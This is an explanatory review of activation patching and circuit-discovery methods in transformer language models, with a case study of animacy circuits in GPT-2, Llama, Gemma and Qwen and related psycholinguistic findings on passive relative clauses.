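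Sufficiency is also a weaker finding in later layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects the head's output and both words. Restoring the head isn't enough, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. Denoising one component at a time therefore tends to find a point through which all the relevant information passes, and noising is better at finding the steps before it.

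### What to replace an activation with

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, but zero isn't a neutral value for a model. Suppose a head's output along some direction is always between 4 and 6, depending on the animacy of the expected noun. Later layers may rely on it being about 5. Setting it to zero removes the information about animacy but also gives those layers a value they never normally receive, so the resulting damage may have little to do with animacy.

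In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has since become a standard test case for patching methods.

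Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, so that each position kept the same grammatical role. In the animacy case, averaging over both types of prompt would remove the information that a person comes next, but averaging over only the "examined" type would keep it.

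An average can still be a value the model never produces. Resample ablation avoids this by taking the value from a run on another prompt. If that prompt is the corrupted member of a minimal pair, resample ablation is the same as noising. Using an unrelated prompt removes more of the original information but also adds information from the new prompt.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes optimal ablation, which uses the constant value that least harms the model's predictions. The paper relied on zero ablation and repeated its main experiments with mean ablation as a check. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between matched prompts over zero or mean ablation in most situations, because patching changes one property and holds the others fixed.

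### Choices that change the result

Both of Nanda's papers recommend the logit difference as the measure of the output. Components add to the residual stream, so a component that raises a logit by 2 usually does so regardless of what the others add. How much this changes the probability depends heavily on the starting probability. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the same increase of 2 can raise it by 1 percentage point or by 40.

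Measuring probability can also miss components that work against a behaviour. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the correct name in IOI sentences. The correct name's probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so it had little room to fall. When Zhang and Nanda patched one of these heads, it fell by 0.022, which did not pass their detection threshold. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference.

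But the logit difference can make a patch look effective when it has only destroyed the model's preference. In the victim example, such a patch would bring the logit difference to 0, giving a normalised effect of (0 + 0.6) / 1.6 = 0.375, as if it had restored over a third of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the correct and incorrect answers separately. A patch that carries information about people should make nouns for people more likely, not just make nouns for things less likely.

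The type of corruption also matters. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, adding random noise and replacing the key words with similar ones (for example, "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum"). In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of MLP effects around layer 16 when the model recalled facts. With word replacement, the peak was two to five times lower. In the IOI task, the heads that copy the correct name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. After noise, they divided their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention recovered about half of the logit difference after noise (0.49) and all of it after word replacement (1.04).

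Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings because such inputs did not occur in training. They recommend word replacement where possible, but they do not dismiss earlier results based on noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. Replacement is also preferable for studying animacy because noise on "examined" removes all information about the verb, so restoring an activation could help for reasons unrelated to the kind of agent the verb requires.

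Even with word replacement, the results depend on which words change. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name in IOI sentences, they detected only one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every variant of the method found all three. So a component that shows no effect in one contrast may show a clear effect in another.

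Patching by position also requires the two prompts to line up token by token, as Punzo and colleagues' pairs do. This is harder when the prompts differ in clause structure. In "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she expect he ate?", the embedded verb is the seventh word in the first sentence and the sixth in the second, so the activation at "to" has no obvious counterpart. Chen and Chin's swap at the main verb avoids this problem. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback when no aligned replacement exists.

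Researchers sometimes patch several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did with MLPs. Zhang and Nanda tested windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers in GPT-2 XL and found peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Layers in a window may have a combined effect that none of them has alone, and patching them all stops corrupted information from entering partway through. With a five-layer window, a peak "at layer 15" therefore reflects the effect of patching layers 13 to 17 together. Zhang and Nanda suggest starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

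Later work has mostly reinforced this advice. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that studies often don't state their choice of replacement value, metric or reference prompts, although the results depend on all three. The textbook-length *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several tests: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, both effects should hold on new prompts, and patching unrelated states should have no effect.

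### Patching the connections between components

Patching a component changes the input of every later component that reads from it, so the result does not show which route the effect takes. Component A might affect the output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, can distinguish them because it changes A's contribution to the input of only one chosen later component.

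Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths and explain it with a small network. It has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times because it has four paths to the output. Numbering them lets a researcher change one path at a time:

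G = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input. With x = 1, the output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. If the other prompt has x = 0, f₀ outputs 0.

- Ordinary patching of f₀ changes both x₁ and x₃ to 0. The output is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, a drop of 10.
- Changing only x₃ gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, a drop of 8. This is f₀'s effect through f₁.
- Changing only x₁ gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, a drop of 2. This is f₀'s direct effect on the output.

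So four fifths of f₀'s effect passes through f₁. The parts add up exactly here because the network adds f₁'s output to f₀'s at the end. In a real model, they often don't add up exactly because later steps are non-linear.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits and found a few in the last layers, including the three that copy the correct name. They then looked for heads that affect where those three attend, and continued until they had a circuit of 26 heads. *APP* (2025) describes an automated version, which adds a head to the circuit if its effect stands out enough from the spread of effects across heads. The requirement is stricter for heads further from the component they affect.

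Researchers can also patch only part of a component's activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, learns a direction in activation space and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along it.

### Testing a whole circuit

A circuit consists of components and the connections, or edges, between them. In a transformer, each component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so researchers can patch each term of that sum separately. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

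They call a circuit faithful if the model behaves the same when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted values. They run the model on the clean prompt and give each component v the input

Σ [ i · z_u + (1 − i) · z′_u ]

The sum runs over all earlier components u. Here i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if not, z_u is u's output in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness score has the same form as the normalised effect:

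faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's logit difference, b is the full model's on the clean prompt and b′ is the full model's on the corrupted prompt. If a circuit in the victim example gave +0.76, its faithfulness would be (0.76 + 0.6) / 1.6 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that reach this level with 1 to 2% of the edges, and Punzo and colleagues also chose 85% as their threshold.

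The score measures sufficiency, or how well the circuit performs the task when everything else is corrupted. To test necessity, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. Wang and colleagues proposed two more criteria: completeness, meaning the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimality, meaning it contains nothing irrelevant. A circuit can be faithful without being complete. If it leaves out heads that make the correct answer less likely, it may outperform the full model and score above 1.

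An average score can also hide large errors. If a circuit's logit difference is too high on half the prompts and too low on the other half, the average may look perfect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore measured the size of the error on each example, ignoring its sign. They applied this to a small two-layer model's induction heads, which continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. By this measure, the standard explanation of these heads accounted for 28.2% of their effect, and 48.6% after the researchers added more paths.

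Punzo and colleagues calculate faithfulness for each pair of prompts and then average the scores. This has a different drawback, because pairs with a small gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted prompts can have a large influence on the average. An error of 0.1 in the logit difference changes a pair's score by 0.05 if the gap is 2, but by 0.5 if the gap is 0.2.

The score also depends on what the test leaves intact. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared a test that keeps only the selected edges with one that keeps every outgoing edge of any component where a selected edge starts. The looser test made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate. The researchers also extracted 75 circuits for a word-copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges, but edges specific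 to one frequency range also helped with the others. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the models computed the task differently. A faithful circuit therefore may not be the only one that passes the test, and finding two different circuits doesn't show that the model uses two mechanisms.

Similarity between two circuits does not reliably predict how well one will work on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues found a moderate overlap (0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1) between the components that GPT-2 small uses to name a word's category and those it uses to name a capital's country. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

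### Estimating the effect from gradients

The number of runs in exhaustive patching is the number of prompt pairs times the number of components, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Testing every edge of GPT-2 small on 500 pairs would take over 16 million runs. For larger models, researchers therefore often use attribution patching, a method that Nanda proposed to estimate the effects without carrying out each patch:

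estimated effect = (new activation − current activation) · gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the logit difference changes as each number in the activation changes. If a patch would change two numbers by 0.5 and −1.0, and their gradients are 2.0 and 0.3, the estimated effect is (0.5 × 2.0) + (−1.0 × 0.3) = 0.7. Estimating the effects for all components takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients. The estimate is exact if the logit difference changes linearly between the two activations, but the change is often nonlinear.

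Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. In the first, a head already gives almost all its attention to one word. Its attention barely changes when its inputs change slightly, so the gradient is close to zero, but the full patch might move the attention to another word. In the second, a component has opposite effects through different paths. For example, if it raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through a later layer, its true effect is 1. If attribution patching overestimates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is 0.

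Kramár and colleagues fix the attention problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for what follows. They reduce cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. They also advise checking the highest-ranked components with real patches, which removes false positives with little extra computation.

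Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges. The score for the edge from u to v is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where L is the logit difference with its sign reversed, so that a positive score means that corrupting the edge harms the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues improved on this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at m points between the corrupted and the clean prompt and uses the average:

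(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))/∂(input of v), for k = 1, …, m

Here e and e′ are the input word vectors for the clean and corrupted prompts, so the model runs on blends of the two.

To see why this helps, suppose the logit difference rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so corrupting it lowers the logit difference by 1. EAP uses the gradient at 3, which is zero, so it gives a score of 0. If the activation changes linearly with the blend, EAP-IG with five points uses the gradients at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Only the gradient at 0.6 is nonzero, so the score is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. More points would bring it closer to 1. Hanna and colleagues found that five points are enough in practice, which makes EAP-IG roughly five times as slow as EAP but still far faster than real patching.

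EAP and EAP-IG were both tested on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". EAP's circuits for this task had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP underestimated the importance of the essential edge from the word vectors to the first MLP. EAP-IG did not have this problem. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, whereas circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's estimates for individual edges were not consistently more accurate than EAP's. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges better.

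*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors of ordinary attribution patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, average errors were between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, one head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

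Most of the error came from the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, and not from any curve in the component's own function. Zhang and Wang therefore add a term to the estimate that measures how the gradient itself changes in the direction of the patch:

corrected effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of the output measure. This takes one extra backward pass per component. For large patches, they divide the change into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the error for some of the combinations, in per cent.

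| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction in one step | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction nearly eliminates the error in some cases and barely reduces it in others, and in Pythia-410M a single step makes the IOI estimates much worse. The ratio of the added term to the original estimate can also help flag unreliable results. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

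These figures are for single components, so they do not directly give the error in the animacy circuits, which Punzo and colleagues found using EAP-IG's edge scores. Punzo and colleagues treat EAP-IG as an approximate ranking and test the selected edges with real patching and ablation. This protects against including edges that don't matter, but less against omissions, because a circuit can reach 85% faithfulness even if the ranking has missed some edges the model uses.

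## Which components carry animacy when a model completes a sentence?

The components that carry animacy are mostly MLPs, from the first layer to the last, at least in the four models for which Punzo and colleagues traced circuits in 2026. Their circuits cover only one task, choosing between a person and a thing after a passive prompt such as "The bridge was inspected by the". Earlier studies only observed how models behave, but they show what an account of such a circuit has to explain.

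### How models respond to animacy

*When Language Models Fall in Love* tested ten models released between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2 small to a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The first test used active BLiMP pairs such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork" and "That book had cleaned a fork". The models gave the sensible sentence a higher probability in more than 80% of these pairs, and some exceeded the human score of about 87%. On passive pairs such as "Lisa was kissed by the boys" and "Lisa was kissed by the blouses", they reached about 80%, compared with 86% for people.

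A model could pass this test just by relying on which words tend to occur together. The paper therefore used stories in which a thing comes alive, where the usual associations give the wrong answer. It took the stories from experiments on the N400 brain response and measured the models' surprisal. Surprisal is −log₂ of a word's probability, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3.

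In one story, a nurse comforts an oar after a boating accident. At the first mention, the models gave "oar" a far lower probability than "sailor" in the same place. By the third mention, both words had risen to similar probabilities. People's brain responses no longer distinguished the two by then, but most models, all except the largest, still showed a statistically significant difference.

The drop could come from repetition alone, since transformers have heads that copy earlier words. A second set of 60 stories avoids this problem. One, about a talking diamond, ends with "The diamond was quite", followed by either "foolish" or "valuable". With the story as context, every model assigned lower surprisal on average to adjectives like "foolish" than to adjectives like "valuable", and large models did so in over 90% of cases. Without the story, this pattern reversed.

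Even so, a model might predict "foolish" from the general tone of the story and ignore the diamond. The last test therefore gave only one clue to animacy, a verb such as "spoke" in "The chair spoke and began to". The paper compared the model's next-word probabilities with those after "The chair began to" and after the same words with a human subject. Across 10,000 such sentences, the added verb clearly shifted every model's predictions towards those for a human subject. In the OPT models, and by a small margin in the LLaMA models, the predictions ended up closer to those for a human than to those for the object without the added verb. The shift varied between sentences. After "The kilt commented and started to", the most likely next word was "walk", while a telephone that "sighed and began to" was still most likely to "ring".

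*Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024) repeated several of these tests on chat models by asking them questions. GPT-4 scored higher than humans on the active BLiMP pairs and very close to them on the passive ones. When asked to rate their surprise at the stories from 0 to 30, the models gave lower ratings as the stories went on. These ratings are weaker evidence than surprisal, because a model may have learned how people react to such stories. The paper's examples also show that BLiMP counts "Galileo is concealed by the horse" as a wrong answer, so some of its pairs contrast people with everything else, including animals.

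A noun's relatedness to the topic competes with animacy when models complete a sentence. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on passives whose last noun was either related or unrelated to the topic. The models generally preferred a typical agent to a thing, but when the choice was between an unrelated person and a related thing, every model did no better than chance. Many gave "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the same sentence with "explorer". In the Pythia models, accuracy on this comparison never rose above chance during training at any size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. A test with only one animate and one inanimate noun could therefore easily confuse relatedness with animacy.

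### The passive-completion test

Punzo and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring each prompt with the average logit difference between person nouns and thing nouns, most of which are unrelated to any given prompt. They used about 450 nouns of each kind for GPT-2 small and Gemma 3 4B, and slightly over 400 for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B.

GPT 5.4 supplied the vocabulary for the prompts in ten groups, such as vehicles or legal matters. Each group had 20 patients, 10 verbs that suggest a person, and 10 verbs that suggest a thing or event. Combining them gives 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 pairs per group and 20,000 in all. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each prompt made sense, and 16,305 pairs passed. The single-token requirement reduced these to 9,532.

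A model succeeded on a pair if its score was positive after the person verb and negative after the thing verb. Guessing would satisfy both conditions 25% of the time. The models succeeded on 45 to 50% of pairs, and GPT-2 small did as well as models about thirty times its size.

A model can fail this strict criterion and still respond to the verb. If the score is +0.9 after "examined" and +0.2 after "blinded", the verb has shifted the score in the right direction, but the pair counts as a failure because the model favours person nouns in both cases. Punzo and colleagues left all failed pairs out of the circuit analysis. They used 500 of the successful pairs to find each model's circuit and the rest to test it.

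### The size of the circuits

They ranked the edges with EAP-IG and took the smallest tested circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. Accuracy is how often the circuit favours the right kind of noun.

| Model | Successful pairs | Edges in the circuit | Nodes they connect | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4,721 (49.5%) | 1,342 | 109 | 0.86 | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4,734 (49.7%) | 16,806 | 508 | 0.92 | 98% |
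| Gemma 3 4B | 4,371 (45.9%) | 4,992 | 156 | 0.88 | 97% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4,300 (45.1%) | 12,017 | 668 | 0.86 | 98% |

Qwen's circuit uses only 1.74% of the model's edges, compared with 7 to 13% for the others. But Qwen has far more edges in total, so its circuit is still about nine times as large as GPT-2's in absolute terms, and it connects more nodes than any of the others. This is a reason to doubt Punzo and colleagues' suggestion that the circuit's small size may explain why it transfers badly to new prompts.

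None of these circuits is very localised. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output), and its circuit uses 109 of them. When Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov studied other tasks in the same model, they looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges. Punzo and colleagues think animacy needs a larger circuit because it combines word meaning with knowledge of which events are plausible.

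The circuit sizes are also approximate, because the search tested only certain numbers of edges. For Qwen, the next size tested below 12,017 edges was 8,836, and that smaller circuit was enough when the researchers repeated the search on the 3,076 pairs that all four models got right.

Random circuits of the same size, matched by edge type and layer where possible, restored almost none of the behaviour. Their faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points lower than that of the real circuits. Searches on three different samples of 500 pairs produced nearly the same circuits, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0.

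These are good controls against chance, but they don't show that the circuits would work for new verbs. There were at most 100 verbs of each kind before filtering, so the discovery and test pairs must share most of their verbs. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger test would keep words and vocabulary groups separate between the two sets.

### Ablating the top 20 edges

Reproducing the behaviour takes thousands of edges, but ablating only a few destroys it. When Punzo and colleagues replaced the values of the 20 highest-ranked edges in each model with those from the other prompt, faithfulness fell to between 0.014 and 0.056.

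They then ablated other groups of 20 edges from the top 200. Ablating the most damaging of these groups still left faithfulness at 0.58 in Qwen and about 0.7 in the other models. When they removed the top 20 edges and searched for a new circuit in what remained, the best one reached a faithfulness of only 0.056. They conclude that the models have a small necessary core and no strong backup circuit that this method can find.

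The result is less surprising given that prompts such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the" differ only in the verb. One of the highest-ranked edges runs from the input to the first MLP. Patching that edge with its value from the "blinded" prompt is close to changing the verb itself to "blinded", which would bring faithfulness to 0. A search for a backup circuit would also fail, because the other edges would carry little information about the original verb.

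The ablation shows that verb information has to pass through these 20 edges, but not that the edges are specialised for animacy. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that the edge from the input to the first MLP in GPT-2 small is also essential for subject-verb agreement. Ablating the same 20 edges during an unrelated task would help to show whether they are specialised.

### From the verb to the prediction

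Punzo and colleagues infer a rough role for each component. In their account, the distinction between the two kinds of verb is available at the start, the first MLP prepares it, later MLPs turn it into a preference for people or things, and attention heads mostly move information between positions. They call this interpretation preliminary, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

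They applied principal component analysis to the verbs' vectors before the first layer. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. In all four models, person verbs and thing verbs formed clearly separate groups along the first two directions, which is fairly strong evidence that the distinction is prominent in the vectors. But the model has not processed the sentence at this point, so the separation comes from the verbs as vocabulary items and would be there in any sentence.

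The evidence for the first MLP is a score that sums the importance of all edges attached to a component. The first MLP has the highest score by a wide margin in GPT-2 and by a much smaller one in Llama, while in Gemma and Qwen it ties with a later MLP for the highest score. The score somewhat favours early components, since the first MLP can send its output to every later layer and so has more edges than a later MLP.

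To find which components produce the preference, the researchers measured how much each one's output adds directly to the score. The largest contributions come mostly from later MLPs, and the first MLP adds little. This is the best-supported step, because the logits are the sum of these contributions, apart from rescaling. The idea that the first MLP "prepares" the information is a guess based on its high importance and small direct effect. Path patching from the first MLP to the later ones could test it.

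The heads' attention patterns look much the same for both kinds of verb, so the difference must be mainly in the content the heads copy. The route from the verb to the last position is clearest in Llama. In two early heads, "by" attends strongly to the verb, and in a later head, the last "the" attends mainly to "by". But that later head is in the last of Llama's 28 layers, so it can influence only the final MLP and the output. If earlier MLPs at the last position also contribute to the preference, information about the verb must reach them through other heads.

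The other models are harder to interpret. Several of GPT-2's important heads attend mainly to the start of the text, which is common in such models and often means little. Gemma's core contains only two heads, and most heads in Qwen's core are in the first layer and attend mainly to the current word or its neighbours. Yet only attention heads can move information about the verb to the last "the", so it probably travels through many heads, each with a small effect. The circuits can't show the route in detail because each node is a whole head or MLP and isn't split by word position.

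### Transfer to other prompts and words

If the circuits handle animacy in general, they should also work on other prompts and other words. Punzo and colleagues tried three variations:

- prompts from BLiMP, such as "Amanda was respected by some", with the original nouns
- the original prompts without the final "the", with about 100 names of people and 100 names of places, organisations, products and works
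- BLiMP prompts with names

The table shows accuracy in per cent, for the full model and then for the circuit.

| Model | BLiMP prompts, original nouns | Original prompts, names | BLiMP prompts, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 → 95 | 100 → 69 | 86 → 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89 → 91 | 100 → 89 | 94 → 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92 → 70 | 100 → 83 | 84 → 47 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84 → 33 | 100 → 79 | 94 → 52 |

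The paper concludes that the circuits transfer well when only the prompts or only the words change, except in Qwen on the BLiMP prompts, but fail to transfer when both change.

It also lists faithfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.92 next to the BLiMP accuracies, but these are almost certainly from the original task, so they aren't evidence that the circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour on BLiMP. The scores are identical for both BLiMP tests and match the original ones. Faithfulness also compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one, and the BLiMP prompts have no corrupted partner.

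The BLiMP accuracies are also hard to interpret, because the correct answer to every one of these prompts is a person. A circuit that always favoured person nouns, whatever the verb, would score 100%. GPT-2's circuit scores higher than the full model with the original nouns (95% against 85%) but only 5% with names. A circuit that had only lost the relevant information would score nearer 50%, so GPT-2's circuit more likely has a fixed bias, towards people among the common nouns and away from them among the names. If so, the 95% is not good evidence of transfer, and the 5% does not prove that the circuit ignores the verb. Adding prompts where the correct answer is a thing would resolve this.

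The test with names on the original prompts is more informative because it keeps the pairs, so faithfulness can be calculated. It was 0.91 for Llama, 0.79 for Gemma, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.53 for GPT-2, which suggests that the circuits partly carry over to names. The full models score 100% only because the researchers again kept just the pairs on which the models succeeded. This left 926 pairs for Llama and 1,378 for Qwen, far fewer than with the original nouns.

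Punzo and colleagues also searched for new circuits on this version of the task and found that they shared many edges with the old ones. In Gemma, the overlap was 0.68. In Llama, 1,358 edges were enough for names, compared with 16,806 for common nouns, and 94% of those 1,358 edges were already in the larger circuit. The models seem to use some of the same machinery for both, but the size of the circuit depends heavily on which words the experimenter counts.

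### Limits of the design

Punzo and colleagues left out pairs that failed the criterion, which excluded more than half of their prompts. Their circuits explain how the models succeed, but not why the models so often fail to meet the criterion or whether the same components are involved in those cases.

"Animate" means a person here, so things that come alive in stories may depend on other components. The tests in *When Language Models Fall in Love* would be a natural next step, because they include a chair that spoke, where "chair" names a typical object and only the verb suggests that it is alive.

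The verbs also differ in more than animacy. The researchers' examples for GPT 5.4 include "rescued", "treated" and "inspected" for people, and "crushed", "flooded" and "erased" for things and events. Nearly all the examples in the second group describe harm or damage. A circuit that separated deliberate, careful acts from destruction would therefore look much like an animacy circuit on these prompts.

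Some of the labels are doubtful as well. "The program was encrypted by the" and "The appeal was blocked by the" are labelled as prompts to complete with a thing, though people often encrypt programs and block appeals. The models' scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by less than 0.2 for "reviewed" and "blocked", but by between 3.4 and 4.5 for "The robe was tailored by the" and "The robe was faded by the". This suggests that the score tracks how strongly a verb implies a person, and that the underlying property is a matter of degree.

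Finally, the prompts concern a noun that has not appeared yet, whereas most probing studies examine nouns that the model has already read.

### What probes find at different layers

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, trained probes for animacy itself, but mainly on the final layer. They used five-word sentences such as "The turtle betrayed the judge" and tried to predict the subject's animacy from each word's vector. In the original GPT, accuracy was nearly perfect at the words after the subject but noticeably lower at the subject itself, possibly because the final layer's vectors mainly serve to predict the next word. Word vectors that ignore context scored at chance everywhere except at the subject, so the later words must have picked up the information from the sentence. This supports the idea that animacy information moves between positions, but it doesn't show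 at which layer.

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, probed every layer of Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in the circuit study. The probes were tested on two-word texts, such as "An apple", for 20 common features of objects, such as being edible. Their average accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7 of 28, declined, and rose slightly at the end. If animacy behaves like these features, it should be easiest to detect fairly early, though not before the first layer.

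Classifiers that identify a noun's role in a sentence work better on later layers. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers at every layer of multilingual BERT to tell subjects from objects in 24 languages. Accuracy was highest in layers 7 to 10 of 12. The training data had no animacy labels, but at layer 10 the classifiers gave animate nouns a 16% higher probability of being the agent than inanimate nouns in the same grammatical role. Information about animacy and grammatical role therefore partly overlaps at that layer.

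Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, used probes to separate plausible sentences from implausible ones. For pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", probes on the late layers, and in some models already on the middle layers, were as accurate as a probe trained on human ratings. For pairs with two animate nouns, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and its reverse, the signal appeared later and was weaker. A probe trained on the first kind of pair did worse on the second, so part of what it detected was probably specific to animacy. These probes read a special token that summarises the whole sentence, and information takes several layers to reach it, so a late peak at that token is compatible with an early peak at the noun.

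In a related patching experiment on six models, including Llama 3.2 3B, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026, *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*) inserted one noun's vector at another noun's position. For example, they replaced the vector for "cherry" with the one for "turmeric" in "The color of a cherry is" and checked whether "yellow" became more likely. Across the six models, narrow categories of animals, trees and food had their main effect at earlier layers than the broader categories that contain them in 61 to 78% of comparisons. Almeida and colleagues interpret this as the order in which models store concepts. But a patch at the noun can work only until the noun's information has been copied to later positions, so the result may instead show when that copying happens.

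In Llama, the components attached to the top 20 edges of the animacy circuit are in layers 0 to 3 and 19 to 27. The early group roughly coincides with the rise in Bogdan's curve, and the late group with the layers where plausibility is easiest to read in other models. The match is only suggestive, because one study concerns verbs and the others nouns or whole sentences. A direct comparison would require training probes for the expected kind of noun at every layer, separately for the verb, "by" and the last "the". These probes would show at which layer the information reaches the position where the model makes its prediction.

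## How does a noun's animacy affect the choice of sentence structure?

English speakers tend to use the passive in a relative clause when the noun it describes is animate. They say "the man who's being punched by the woman" far more often than "the man that the woman is punching". When the noun is inanimate, they use the active more readily, as in "the sandbag that the woman is punching". Some language models have a similar tendency, while others have none or the opposite one. Here a noun affects the grammar of the words after it, whereas in Punzo and colleagues' completion task a verb affected which noun came next.

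### The effect in people

Psycholinguists usually study this choice by showing people pictures and asking them questions they can answer with a relative clause. Li and colleagues cite three English studies of this kind, with 82, 30 and 16 speakers, which all found that the head noun's animacy affects the choice. Others have found that animacy affects relative clauses in Spanish, Japanese and Mandarin.

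There are two main explanations. According to the accessibility account, animate nouns come to mind easily, so speakers prefer to make them subjects. In "the man who's being punched by the woman", "the man" corresponds to the subject of the relative clause, while in "the man that the woman is punching" it corresponds to the object. According to the competition account, similar nouns such as "man" and "woman" interfere with each other in memory, and the passive helps by postponing the second noun.

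Both accounts predict more passives for a man punched by a woman than for a sandbag punched by a woman, so researchers also need inanimate agents to tell the accounts apart. Li and colleagues drew 20 scenes that each contained all four combinations of animate and inanimate agents and patients, and five English speakers described them. The table shows what each account predicts and how often the speakers used the passive.

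| Head noun | Agent | Example | Accessibility predicts | Competition predicts | Passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animate | animate | a boy lifted by a woman | more passives | more passives | 96% |
| animate | inanimate | a boy lifted by balloons | more passives | fewer passives | 95% |
| inanimate | inanimate | a box lifted by balloons | fewer passives | more passives | 82% |
| inanimate | animate | a box lifted by a woman | fewer passives | fewer passives | 63% |

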